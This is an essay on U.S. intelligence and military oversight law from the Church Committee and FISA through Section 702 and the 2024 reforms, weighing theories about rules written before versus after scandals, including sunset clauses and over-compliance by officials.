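# How oversight built after past abuses might reshape military and intelligence AI

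## From exposed abuses to statutes, 1974 to 2024

In the United States, much of the law that restrains spying, covert action and interrogation began with a scandal. A reporter, a leaker or a court exposed an abuse, an official inquiry followed, and Congress or the president wrote a rule that stood for decades. This process produced the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which put foreign-intelligence wiretapping inside the country under a special court, and it has recurred several times since. The question is whether such rules weakened the agencies in the rare moments when their capabilities mattered most, and what the answer implies now that agencies and armies use AI to sift communications and propose targets.

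The capability loss from a rule is whatever an agency can no longer do, or does more slowly, because of that rule. A ban on opening mail eliminates a source of information, while a requirement to ask a judge first mostly adds delay and paperwork. The loss excludes failures that would have happened without the rule, so it is hard to measure. Nobody can test, for example, how 2001 would have gone under the law of 1973. An after-crisis rule responds to an abuse or disaster that is already public, while an advance rule comes before the harm has caused a public crisis. Most American intelligence law consists of after-crisis rules, and the largest single batch dates from the 1970s.

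### What the Church Committee found

On 22 December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported on the front page of the *New York Times* that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had spied on antiwar activists at home for more than a decade, in breach of its charter. President Gerald Ford appointed a commission under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller, and the charges before it soon grew to include twenty years of opening Americans' mail. In January 1975 the Senate voted 82 to 4 to create its own inquiry, led by Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho. Over 16 months his investigators interviewed some 800 witnesses and reviewed 110,000 documents, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*.

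The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) reported that the CIA opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million first-class letters between 1953 and 1973 and used them to build an index of almost 1.5 million names. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) opened at least 130,000 more. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, obtained millions of private telegrams from three telegraph companies under a secret arrangement that ran from 1947 to 1975. FBI headquarters held over 500,000 domestic intelligence files, and the bureau at one point listed at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency.

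Besides collecting information, FBI agents set out to disrupt and discredit groups they considered a threat to the social order, under a program code-named COINTELPRO. Martin Luther King Jr. was among the targets. The tactics included anonymous attempts to break up marriages.

The committee traced this to programs that began with limited aims, such as catching spies or preventing violence, and then spread. The FBI investigated the NAACP, the civil rights organization, for more than twenty-five years to see whether it had Communist connections, although a report from the first year had found that it tended to avoid them. One witness, who had coordinated a 1970 plan for more illegal domestic spying, described how officials might start by watching bombers, move on to "the kid with a picket sign" and end up watching anyone with a rival candidate's bumper sticker.

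The Church Committee's *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (1975) covers plots in five countries. American officials had initiated plots to kill Fidel Castro of Cuba and Patrice Lumumba of the Congo. Some of the plots against Castro involved organized crime figures, and the CIA sent poison to the Congo to kill Lumumba. Castro survived, and Congolese rivals killed Lumumba. Rafael Trujillo of the Dominican Republic, Ngo Dinh Diem of South Vietnam and General René Schneider of Chile died in the course of coup plots that American officials had encouraged or known about. The senators often could not establish who had authorized what, because officials had used euphemisms so that presidents could deny knowledge. They concluded that, short of war, the United States should not engage in assassination.

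The committee acknowledged that intelligence work had at times prevented bombings and foreign spying. The CIA's historical account, *A Look Back … The Church Committee Meets*, records the committee's conclusion that the country needed a capability for covert action, with proper safeguards. Critics immediately argued that the inquiries undermined the agencies' security and credibility. The committee's vice chairman, the Texas Republican John Tower, agreed that there had been excesses but warned Congress against restraining the president unnecessarily. Public attention swung away from the abuses when gunmen murdered Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Greece, on 23 December 1975. The murder was weak evidence against the inquiry, since a magazine and an Athens newspaper, not the committee, had printed Welch's name.

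### The reforms of 1974 to 1980

Reporters exposed CIA operations in Chile in September 1974, and the first rule, the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, became law by the end of December, before the committee existed. It barred the CIA from spending money on covert action unless the president found the operation important to national security and told Congress about it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*, this was the first statutory basis for congressional oversight of such operations.

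Ford then issued Executive Order 11905 in February 1976. The Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* notes that the order forbade political assassination. Ford's attorney general, Edward Levi, wrote guidelines for FBI domestic investigations.

Then the Senate created a permanent intelligence committee. Subcommittees had nominally supervised the CIA before, but in Church's words "the watchdog committee never really watched the dog." The CIA helped shape the new oversight. *How We Got SSCI with a Little Help from CIA*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, describes CIA officials objecting to a duty to keep senators informed of "all" intelligence activities, because no director could know of them all and the wording "would commit us to a lie." Senate staff explained that they mainly wanted to hear about sensitive and unusual operations, and they struck the word. The Senate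 passed the measure, Resolution 400, by 72 to 22 on 19 May 1976, and the House set up its own committee in 1977.

President Jimmy Carter replaced Ford's order with Executive Order 12036 in January 1978 and signed FISA that October. Carter's order required the agencies to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed," including about illegal activities and significant failures, and the Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 wrote that duty into statute. Under the act, if urgency prevented advance notice of a covert action, the president had to report it afterwards "in a timely fashion." The act also cut the number of committees entitled to hear about covert action from eight to two, which eased a burden the CIA had complained about in 1976, when the number of overseers was growing.

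In December 1981 President Ronald Reagan revoked Carter's order and issued Executive Order 12333. It kept the ban on assassination and, with later amendments, still governs most American intelligence collection abroad.

### How a FISA order works

Before 1978, presidents wiretapped suspected foreign agents on their own authority. The Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that the government needed a warrant to wiretap purely domestic threats, but it did not decide whether the same rule applied to foreign agents. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 generally required a court order to wiretap foreign agents in the United States.

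Suppose FBI agents want to tap the phone of an engineer in Ohio, an American citizen they suspect of working for a foreign intelligence service. Their application must identify her, set out the facts against her, and describe the phone and the information they want. It must also propose minimization procedures, which limit how the government may keep, use and share what it picks up about Americans. A senior official certifies that foreign intelligence is a "significant purpose" of the tap. The attorney general or one of a few named deputies must then approve the application, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA)* (2024).

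The application goes to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a group of 11 federal judges chosen by the chief justice. The judge normally hears only the government, since the engineer cannot know about the case. When a case raises a novel legal question, the court is supposed to appoint an independent adviser unless it finds that inappropriate.

The U.S. Code's *Issuance of Order*, the section of FISA on approving wiretaps, requires the judge to find probable cause to believe that the engineer is an agent of a foreign power and that such an agent is using, or is about to use, the phone in question. The judge may not treat her as a foreign agent solely because of speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects. Because she is a U.S. person (a citizen, a permanent resident or an American company), the judge also checks that the official certification is not clearly erroneous.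 If the application meets all the requirements, the judge must approve the tap, with changes if necessary.

An ordinary criminal wiretap requires probable cause about a crime, while a FISA order requires it about who the target works for. This lets agents listen before they can prove an offense, although for an American the legal definition of a foreign agent depends largely on conduct that may be criminal. The order on the engineer lasts up to 90 days, and the government can ask to extend it. Orders against a foreign government, or against a foreign agent who is not a U.S. person, can last a year.

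FISA also has an emergency exception that lets the attorney general authorize a tap before a judge approves it. The attorney general must inform a judge at that moment and file the full application within seven days. If the judge refuses, the tap stops, and the government may not use the results as evidence. It also may not use what it learned about Americans without their consent unless the information points to a threat of death or serious injury.

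This emergency exception removes the wait for a judge but does not lower the standard of proof, because the attorney general must first determine that the facts would support an ordinary order. An agent with a strong case and no time therefore loses very little capability under FISA, but the exception does not help one who has only a hunch, however urgent the matter.

### The swing toward wider powers, 2001 to 2008

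After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress loosened limits on surveillance. Part of the blame for the attacks fell on "the wall," the rules and habits that had separated FBI intelligence investigators from criminal investigators, and Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act within 45 days. The act introduced the "significant purpose" test; officials had previously certified that foreign intelligence was "the purpose" of the surveillance. It also let judges issue orders that followed a target across phones and providers, and raised the maximum length of orders against foreign agents who were not U.S. persons from 90 days to 120. That December, Congress extended the emergency window from 24 hours to 72.

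President George W. Bush also went around FISA by secretly authorizing the NSA to intercept, without court orders, international calls and messages of people in the United States whom it linked to terrorism. The *New York Times* revealed the program in December 2005. As after earlier scandals, Congress passed a statute, but the FISA Amendments Act of July 2008 gave much of the practice a legal footing instead of ending it. The act lengthened the emergency window again, to seven days. Its main change was Section 702, which allowed the government to collect communications from foreigners abroad without individual court orders.

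Under Section 702, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a yearly certification describing how the agencies will choose targets, minimize what they collect, and let staff search it. The special court reviews those procedures and can approve the program for up to a year, but no judge reviews the individual targets. An analyst doesn't need probable cause. The target only has to be a non-U.S. person whom the analyst reasonably believes to be abroad and whose communications the government expects to yield foreign intelligence. The agencies can then compel American communications companies to hand over the target's messages. In exigent circumstances, the agencies can start collecting before the certification reaches the court, but the government must submit it within seven days.

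McDaniel (2026) reported in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that the agencies collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners in this way each year. According to the government, more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the results. That figure doesn't show how much the agencies could have learned by other means.

If the engineer in Ohio writes to one of those foreigners, her message enters the database too, with no order against her. An FBI employee may later search the database for her name or email address. The rules for these searches, called U.S. person queries, have been the most disputed part of Section 702. The 2008 act did tighten the rules for targeting Americans abroad. *Categories of FISA*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, contrasts Section 702 with the companion sections on these Americans,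 which require the government to show the court probable cause, just as it would at home. Previously the attorney general's approval had been enough.

### Later turns of the cycle

The pattern also extended to the armed forces. In the table, "Pentagon" means the U.S. Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

| Abuse | Exposed | Rule that followed | Delay |
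|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. soldiers killed hundreds of civilians at My Lai, Vietnam (1968) | November 1969 | Pentagon directive creating a law-of-war program, November 1974 | 5 years |
| Iran-Contra: Reagan's officials secretly sold arms to Iran and sent proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua | November 1986 | Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 1991, August 1991 | 4 years 9 months |
| U.S. soldiers abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib, Iraq (2003) | April 2004 | Detainee Treatment Act, December 2005 | 1 year 8 months |
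| The NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk, as its former contractor Edward Snowden disclosed | June 2013 | USA FREEDOM Act, June 2015 | 2 years |
| FBI staff searched Section 702 data for Americans without proper grounds | October 2019, in a declassified court opinion | Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which renewed Section 702, April 2024 | 4 years 6 months |

FISA itself took three years and ten months from Hersh's article. Compared with the 45 days it took to pass the PATRIOT Act, these intervals suggest that Congress widens powers after an attack much faster than it narrows them after an abuse. The comparison is rough because the table includes only scandals that led to a rule, and leaves out any that led nowhere. A scandal can also lead to broader authority, as the 2005 wiretapping story did.

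Abuses often stay hidden for longer than it takes to make rules once they are exposed. The CIA had opened letters for two decades before outsiders learned of it, and the NSA had collected telegrams for nearly three. The killings at My Lai stayed hidden for 20 months and the abuse at Abu Ghraib for less than a year. Surveillance leaves no bodies and its victims rarely know of it, so it can go on far longer before it is exposed.

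Congress had set up its permanent committees partly to end this dependence on leaks, and their record is mixed. In Iran-Contra, the Reagan administration exploited the loose wording of the 1980 law. Reagan approved an arms sale and instructed the CIA not to tell the committees, and Congress learned of the affair from the press ten months later. In 1989 Congress gave the CIA an independent inspector general. Its 1991 act required presidents to put covert-action findings in writing and barred them from approving an operation retroactively, but kept the "timely fashion" phrase. Snowden's disclosures were also leaks. Langston (2015) argued in *Rediscovering Congressional Intelligence Oversight* that congressional hearings had by then slid back to the deference of the years before 1974. He writes as an admirer of Church, but Iran-Contra and the Snowden disclosures fit his complaint.

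The FBI searches came to light without a leaker, through rules adopted after two earlier scandals. Government lawyers reported the searches to the special court, the court criticized them in its opinions, and officials released those opinions under the USA FREEDOM Act's declassification requirement.

The later statutes both limited and expanded surveillance powers. The USA FREEDOM Act ended the bulk collection of phone records, but it also let an agency keep monitoring a foreign target for up to 72 hours after he turned up inside the United States, if a gap would threaten someone's life. The 2024 act requires FBI staff to get approval from a supervisor or a lawyer before a U.S. person query, and from the deputy director if the name belongs to an elected official, a candidate or a journalist. With narrow exceptions, they may not run such a query solely to find evidence of a crime. The act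 also raised the limit on wiretap orders against foreign agents who are not U.S. persons from 120 days to a year.

### What a president can change alone

The rules of the past fifty years differ greatly in how easily someone can undo them. Hughes-Ryan, FISA, the oversight acts of 1980 and 1991, the inspector general act of 1989, the Detainee Treatment Act, the USA FREEDOM Act and the 2024 act are all statutes, which only Congress can repeal. Executive orders 11905, 12036 and 12333 bind the agencies as long as a president leaves them in place. A defense secretary can rewrite the directive behind the Pentagon's law-of-war program, and later attorneys general did rewrite Levi's FBI guidelines. The Senate's intelligence committee exists by resolution. Its designers deliberately avoided a statute because the committee claimed a right to release secrets over a president's objection, and a law to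 that effect would have provoked an immediate constitutional fight.

Carter's order lasted less than four years, but its reporting duty survived because Congress had copied it into the 1980 act before Reagan took office. Limits on interrogation followed a similar path. The Detainee Treatment Act held Pentagon interrogators to the Army's manual, President Barack Obama extended the manual to the CIA by order in 2009, and Congress wrote that extension into law in 2015, while people still disputed whether the banned methods had ever produced anything useful. In 1975 the Church Committee asked for a statute banning assassination, but the ban still exists only in an executive order, which does not define assassination.

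Statutes also change. The official notes to FISA's section on wiretap orders list amendments in fourteen different years, and the only one before 2000 was a renumbering. Several later amendments only postponed a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless Congress renews it. The PATRIOT Act's authority to follow a target between providers expired under such a clause in March 2020, and the text returned to its wording of 25 October 2001, the day before the act became law. Section 702 expired in June 2026, although existing court approvals allow collection until 17 March 2027, as Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Congress put expiry dates on several powers it granted after 2001 but not on any of the restrictions it enacted in 1978, 1980 and 1991.

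## What theory says about rules written before and after a scandal

During the two decades in which CIA officers opened Americans' mail, members of Congress could have questioned the agency at any time but seldom did. Political scientists explain this neglect by comparing what legislators gain from supervising an agency with what they give up to do it. Legal scholars have debated a related question, whether it is better to write rules for spies and soldiers in calm years or in the months after a scandal.

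### Why oversight comes late

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways for a legislature to oversee an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators examine samples of the agency's work on their own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, they create procedures that let citizens and interest groups inspect the agency's decisions and seek a remedy, and they step in when someone complains. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms. Patrols take time and mostly turn up conduct that no voter minds, while complaints reach legislators without a search, and resolving them earns gratitude. On this view, a Congress that holds few hearings may still control its agencies well.

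Fire-alarm oversight requires someone outside the agency to notice a problem. A farmer whose subsidy stops will write to his senator, but people whose letters the CIA photographed and resealed did not know they had anything to complain about. In *Congressional Supervision of America's Secret Agencies* (2004), Loch Johnson, a political scientist who had been Frank Church's assistant during the 1975 inquiry, disputed the more optimistic theories of oversight as applied to intelligence. He concluded that weak review by Congress had allowed a dangerous erosion of civil liberties. Some legislators did not want to hear about problems. In 1973 the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, tried to give Senator John Stennis a full account of the agency's operations abroad. "No, no, my boy, don't tell me," Stennis answered, according to Johnson's *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (2003).

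Johnson argues that shocks drive intelligence oversight. In his model, as summarized in Lawfare's review of his book *Spy Watching*, members of Congress neglect the agencies until a scandal or failure forces them to pay attention. They then hold a short, well-publicized investigation and monitor the agencies closely for a while to prevent a recurrence. After a severe shock, they may also write new laws. Following the NSA disclosures of 2013, Johnson called Congress "a reactive institution," according to the University of Georgia's *Congressional oversight*.

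The sequence fits most American cases since 1974. But the explanation can become circular if an observer identifies a shock only by the size of the response, so a fair test needs a separate measure of the scandal, such as the amount of press coverage. Not all committees behave this way, either. Johnson cites counts by the political scientist Joel Aberbach, who found that patrols had become more common than responses to alarms, but Aberbach studied domestic policy.

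Amy Zegart interviewed more than eighty officials, legislators and staff members for *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* (2011) and concluded that members of Congress do so little between shocks because of elections. Iowa's senators learn about farming because Iowa's farmers reward them for it. No state has a comparable bloc of voters who care about intelligence, and secrecy stops members from telling constituents about their good work. Of the 25,189 interest groups in a 2008 directory, only 1,101 dealt with foreign policy of any kind.

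Members therefore join the intelligence committees knowing little and leave early. Only two of the 535 members of the Congress that sat in 2009 and 2010 had ever worked for an intelligence agency. The House limits service on its intelligence committee to four terms, and the Senate had a limit of eight years until 2005. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate committee, said that learning the basics usually took half of that time. In 2005 the House committee held 23 hearings, compared with 104 for the Foreign Affairs Committee. Zegart acknowledges that hearing counts miss staff phone calls and the plans that officials drop because they fear a hearing.

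If Zegart is right, legislators will rarely write careful rules in calm years. Durbin, in *The CIA and the Politics of US Intelligence Reform*, is also pessimistic about crises, when policymakers focus on avoiding blame and finding scapegoats and pay little attention to the content of reform. He thinks major changes happen when leaders broadly agree about a foreign threat, or when outsiders break the agencies' control of information, often through leaks. The PATRIOT Act fits the first condition, and the reforms of the 1970s fit the second.

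### Timidity, aggression and ordinary caution

Scandals also change how much risk officials will take. Jack Goldsmith headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in 2003 and 2004. The office tells the rest of the executive branch whether its plans are lawful. In *The Terror Presidency* (2007), he writes that presidents and members of Congress press the intelligence agencies to act at the edges of the law, then fail to protect them when things go wrong. The agencies start avoiding risk, politicians accuse them of timidity, and the pressure resumes. Goldsmith calls these "cycles of timidity and aggression" and counts himself among the causes, because in June 2004 he withdrew a legal opinion that protected CIA interrogators.

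Goldsmith attributes the timid phase to fear of punishment. In *Preserving the Rule of Law in the Fight Against Terrorism* (2007), he told a Senate committee that CIA officers dread "retroactive discipline." Even with strong legal and political support beforehand, an officer expects that other people may later punish him under different rules, in a different political climate. CIA leaders encouraged officers to buy insurance against legal bills. Vague laws added to the fear. A lawyer who cannot call an operation clearly legal can only describe degrees of risk, and an officer who hears that a criminal statute might apply will hesitate.

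After the attacks of 2001, officials feared both the law and another attack. Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA and later the CIA, often said that he would use every power the law allowed and play so close to the line that his "spikes will have chalk on them."

Goldsmith was describing what he had seen from September 2002 onward. He also called the fear of retroactive discipline a main cause of caution before the attacks, but he was not in government then, so that claim relies on what others told him or wrote. The mechanism is still plausible. It leads to over-compliance, in which officials refuse to do what a rule permits because they are confused or fear blame. FBI staff did this when they kept intelligence and criminal investigators further apart than the wall's written procedures required.

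Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, had questioned the complaint about timidity two years earlier. *Danger in 'Fixing' CIA* (2005) argued that civil servants are inevitably risk-averse and that nobody would want them to behave like commodity speculators. Intelligence work strengthens the tendency because the public remembers failures and rarely hears of successes. Suppose the CIA recruits more Americans with relatives in the Middle East, as its critics urged. If one turns out to be a mole, the official who approved him is disgraced. If the recruits do well, the improvement is gradual and nobody gets much credit. Posner added that criticizing the agencies as timid would make them even more cautious, because it reminds everyone what a failure does to a career.

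Posner's examples involve no statute and no scandal. They suggest that the CIA would have been cautious even without the reforms of the 1970s, so a critic who attributes all of its hesitation to those reforms overstates their effect. Both Goldsmith and Posner can be right, because Goldsmith was mostly explaining why caution rises and falls, while Posner was explaining why there is always a good deal of it.

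### A break-even calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on over-compliance. Suppose a rule prevents abuses that would do 10 units of harm a year. An emergency arises once in 20 years on average, and a failure during one would do 500 units of harm. The rule's expected yearly harm is the chance of an emergency that year, times the added chance that the rule causes a failure, times the harm from that failure.

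If officials follow the rule as written and it adds a 10 percent chance of failure, the expected loss is 1/20 × 0.10 × 500, or 2.5 units a year. The rule's benefit is 10 units a year, so a country still gains a net 7.5 units a year by keeping it. If over-compliance raises the added chance of failure to 50 percent, the expected loss rises to 12.5 units a year. The rule does more harm than good when the added chance is above 40 percent.

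Now suppose the rule has an emergency exception like the one in FISA. Assume that it always prevents the failure when officials invoke it, but that they misuse it enough to cause 1 unit of harm a year.

| Case | Harm prevented by the rule | Harm let in by the exception | Expected loss in emergencies | Net value per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule followed as written, no exception | 10 | 0 | 2.5 | +7.5 |
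| Over-compliance, no exception | 10 | 0 | 12.5 | −2.5 |
| Rule followed as written, officials invoke the exception in 4 of 5 cases that need it | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | +8.5 |
| Over-compliance, officials invoke it in 4 of 5 cases | 10 | 1 | 2.5 | +6.5 |
| Over-compliance, officials invoke it in 1 of 5 cases | 10 | 1 | 10 | −1 |

When officials follow the rule as written, the exception adds only 1 unit a year, and it would not be worth having if it let in more than 2 units of abuse. Where over-compliance is severe, the exception could make the rule worthwhile, but only if officials invoke it in more than 28 percent of the cases that need it. Frightened officials may well invoke it less often, since whoever signs an emergency approval is personally responsible for it. Exceptions are therefore a more reliable remedy for delay than for fear. Clear wording and legal protection for people who act in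 good faith would do more to reduce fear.

The result is just as sensitive to the size of the disaster. If a failure caused a loss of 2,000 units instead of 500, the rule would break even only if officials followed it exactly. People who imagine a nuclear bomb in a city will therefore reject rules that people who imagine a smaller attack accept, even if they agree about everything else.

The harms and benefits of a rule are hard to measure from experience. A rule that adds a 10 percent chance of failure in an emergency that comes every 20 years would cause one failure every 200 years, on average, and even the over-compliant version would cause only one every 40 years. A few decades without a failure, or a single disaster, is therefore weak evidence of how much harm a rule does. The benefits are no easier to observe, because abuses can stay secret for decades. Researchers have to look at smaller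 events, such as requests that officials refused or delayed.

### The case for writing rules in advance

The oldest argument for advance rules is precommitment, in which people limit their later choices because they expect to choose badly under pressure. A legislature that expects to be frightened after an attack can decide in advance which powers to grant and for how long. Its members also draft more fairly when they don't yet know which party will hold the presidency or whom the rule will hurt. If Goldsmith is right about fear, rules written in a calm year may have another advantage. With nobody under investigation, drafters can spell out what officials may do as well as what they may not, and officials are less likely to read the rule as an accusation.

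In *The Emergency Constitution*, the law professor Bruce Ackerman (2004) predicted a downward cycle in which politicians pass repressive laws after each attack, a different group strikes a few years later, and the public demands even harsher laws. He thought four or five attacks on the scale of 11 September would devastate civil liberties by 2050. He proposed allowing strong measures for a short time and ruling out permanent ones. He rejected an absolute defense of existing rights because he thought no democratic government could keep public support unless it calmed panic and acted to prevent a second strike.

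Ackerman wanted Congress to act before the next attack, and to authorize short detentions on reasonable suspicion as part of the bargain, according to The American Prospect's *Just Posted on TAP Online* (2006). In The American Prospect, he described a scheme with a built-in timetable. A president could declare an emergency alone for only a week or two while Congress considered it. A majority of both houses could then extend the emergency powers for two months. The next two-month extension would need 60 percent, the one after that 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent. After about half a year, 21 of the 100 senators could end the emergency by refusing to extend it. Ackerman said he had no stake in the exact figures. The rising threshold matters because emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency, and a simple majority can easily get used to renewing them.

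*In Case of Emergency* (2009), by Stephen Holmes, also a law professor, answers the objection that rules slow people down when speed matters. Holmes describes two nurses who came to give his daughter a transfusion while she lay in a coma. One read the blood type aloud from the bag and the other from the chart, then they swapped and read again. They took the time for this routine, though seconds mattered, because people under stress fixate on one danger and miss another. A practiced rule also saves time, since nobody has to work out what to do.

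Holmes concedes that the comparison between emergency rooms and counterterrorism is loose. Emergency rooms see the same problems again and again, and a blood type has one right answer, while a terrorist attack may be unlike anything before it. He replies that the people responding to an attack, like medical staff, still panic and dislike admitting mistakes. His argument supports rules about how officials decide, such as requiring a second reader or a written record, better than it supports rules about what they may decide. Holmes also shows how a bad rule can block a good one. Infections in Michigan's intensive care units fell by two thirds in the three months after a five-step checklist was introduced, but a federal office then prohibited the checklist because of its own rules on patient consent.

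### Doubts about advance rules

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the main difficulty in timing rules. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, making change slow and expensive. The Collingridge dilemma suggests that rules written in advance will often address the wrong problem. Collingridge recommended that governments, rather than wait, make decisions they can easily reverse, so that mistakes do less damage.

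A lasting rule written after one crisis works like an advance rule when the next one comes, so it can fit new circumstances just as poorly. Congress wrote FISA after a scandal, but it was the standing law when the terrorist emergency of 2001 arrived. Goldsmith told the Senate that the statute rested on the technology of 1978 and did not suit a search for small groups using disposable phones and encrypted email. The parts of such rules most likely to age well are those that do not mention a device, such as FISA's requirement of probable cause about a person, which has remained in place as telephones have changed.

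Law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that even well-written advance rules bind presidents. *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009) compares the responses to the 2001 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis. Legislatures, they argue, lack the motive and the information to prepare for a crisis, and are too slow to manage it once it begins. Advance rules are fair because nobody knows whom they will hurt, but for the same reason no group fights for them. Public outrage occasionally supplies the motive, as it did after Watergate, when Congress passed framework statutes such as the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which limits military deployments without its approval. Then new presidents arrive, the coalition behind the statute breaks up, and Congress loses the will to enforce it.

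Presidents can even use a statute written to restrain them as a source of power. Congress passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in 1977 to restrict the president's power to seize property in a crisis, and after September 2001 the Bush administration used it to cut off al Qaeda's money. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 is another weak restraint. The Miller Center's *Emergencies, Congress, and the Executive* describes it as regulating emergencies "in the lightest of ways" and cites a count of 123 statutes that authorize emergency or crisis measures. Ackerman thought the act needed radical revision.

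Posner and Vermeule later went further in *The Executive Unbound*, calling the statutes on foreign affairs "dead letters," according to the Claremont Review of Books' *A review of The Executive Unbound*. The reviewer disagreed, arguing that ambitious politicians check one another often and reliably. Goldsmith's testimony also counts against their view. He describes senior officials who openly worried about prosecution and an executive branch in which nothing significant happened without a lawyer's approval. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he argued in a later book that the presidency is very powerful but constrained, and that no CIA program had ever faced as much scrutiny as the agency's detention and interrogation program.

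Much of this disagreement is about who enforces a rule. Posner and Vermeule are persuasive that Congress seldom does so in a crisis. But officials know that prosecutors, inspectors general and courts may act years later. Bush's warrantless wiretapping gives each side some support, because FISA did not stop the president but the program ended up under statute and a court's supervision. Posner and Vermeule's argument is therefore stronger for rules without penalties, such as the War Powers Resolution, than for rules that expose individuals to criminal charges. Their argument also conflicts with the complaint that the reforms of the 1970s crippled the agencies. A rule that presidents can ignore in an emergency takes little capability away from the agencies at that point, although it may still make junior officials timid beforehand.

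### After-crisis rules and sunset clauses

The most developed argument about rules written after a crisis concerns financial regulation. In 2005 Roberta Romano of Yale Law School published a critique of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 in response to accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. She reviewed the existing studies of several of the act's requirements for company boards, auditors and executives, and found little evidence that they would protect investors. In her account, legislators facing an election and a falling stock market adopted proposals that advocates had already prepared, with hardly any debate about whether they worked. Such laws persist because repealing them is as hard as passing any other law. She later proposed that laws passed in a crisis should expire after a fixed period unless Congress reviews and reenacts them.

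Civil libertarians similarly worry that frightened legislators, acting hastily after an attack, will give the executive whatever it asks for. In *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*, Vermeule (2008) examined three antiterrorism statutes passed within a year of the 2001 attacks on the United States and the 2005 attacks on London, and found that the executives got less than they wanted. In 2001, Congress narrowed the authorization for war to those connected with the attacks. In November 2005, the British government lost a House of Commons vote that changed its bill decisively.

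Vermeule and Eric Posner attribute such concessions to relative impatience. Legislators are in a hurry, but a president whom the public will blame for the next disaster may be in a greater hurry, and will make concessions to get a law sooner. They still conclude that Congress gives the executive most of what it asks for, and much more power than it had before the crisis.

In their earlier *Accommodating emergencies*, Eric Posner and Vermeule questioned Ackerman's worry that emergency powers accumulate. They argued that nobody has identified a mechanism that lets such powers grow but prevents them from shrinking. Sunset clauses can reduce them, as one did when a PATRIOT Act power expired in 2020.

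John Coffee of Columbia Law School defended laws passed after crises in a 2012 article on the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform after 2008. He argued that banks block reform in normal times because they are few and have a great deal at stake, while investors are numerous and poorly organized. A crash angers enough voters, and attracts enough ambitious politicians, to overcome that advantage for a short time. Then public attention fades and the industry works to weaken the law. In his view, waiting for a calmer moment usually means getting no law at all. He opposed sunset clauses because a restriction that Congress must reenact in a quiet year, while the banks lobby against it, will probably expire.

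Romano and Coffee both expect major financial laws to follow crises. Romano worries more that a bad law will survive, and Coffee that a good law will never pass or will soon disappear. Which danger is greater depends on who is organized. In intelligence, the agencies are well organized and hold the secret information, while the people they might spy on are scattered and mostly unaware. An expiry date on a surveillance power makes the agencies return to Congress and justify it, but if a restriction had an expiry date, they could wait for it to lapse. By Coffee's reasoning, Congress has therefore been right since 1978 to put time limits on several new powers and leave the restrictions permanent.

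Supporters of sunset clauses say that, besides helping to correct mistakes, a deadline can help a bill to pass. It did so in 2001, when House Republicans who cared about civil liberties rebelled and obtained both narrower powers and expiry dates in the PATRIOT Act. A deadline also requires legislators to review a program by a set date whether or not there has been a scandal, which partly answers Zegart's point about incentives. Other proposals extend the idea to emergency powers in general. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* recommends a two-year limit on any emergency a president declares. The Cato Institute would require Congress to reapprove programs under the 1977 economic powers act every year.

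Expiry dates can also cause problems. Renewal can become a formality, which is why Ackerman wanted the threshold for renewal to rise. A power can lapse while officials still rely on it, as Section 702 did in 2026. Officials who expect the law to change every few years also have more reason to fear retroactive discipline. A permanent restriction, however, can become harmful through over-compliance without anyone being required to notice. Congress could keep a restriction permanent but require regular published reviews, which would meet part of Romano's concern without giving the agencies the opening that Coffee feared.

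### Observations that would separate the theories

To learn whether a rule reduced capability in an emergency, an investigator would have to find an action that officials wanted to take but did not. The rule was responsible if its text prohibited the action, and over-compliance was responsible if the text allowed it. An exception that officials knew about but did not use would be especially strong evidence of over-compliance. If the same mistakes occurred in offices where the rule did not apply, Richard Posner's ordinary caution would be the better explanation. Goldsmith's theory also implies that lawful but risky activity should fall after investigations and prosecutions, most of all in the units that investigators examined, and recover after attacks.

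Ackerman's hopes for a framework would gain support if a president in a crisis gave up something he badly wanted because an earlier law prohibited it. Compliance is weak evidence when the president had little reason to break the law. Eric Posner and Vermeule's view would gain support if presidents routinely ignored such laws without consequences. A case in which officials broke the law in secret and courts or prosecutors later forced a change would be mixed evidence. Collingridge's dilemma predicts that rules written early for a new technology will need heavy amendment or will miss the harm that eventually occurs, especially if they name particular devices.

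Rules written after a crisis can be tested by comparing a statute's provisions with the causes that investigators later established. Romano's view predicts that the two will match poorly and that advocates had drafted many of the provisions for other purposes. Coffee's view predicts that similar bills failed in the quiet years before the crisis, and that agencies or industries regained some of what they had lost once attention moved on. It would count against Coffee's view if legislators had passed many strict rules without a scandal.

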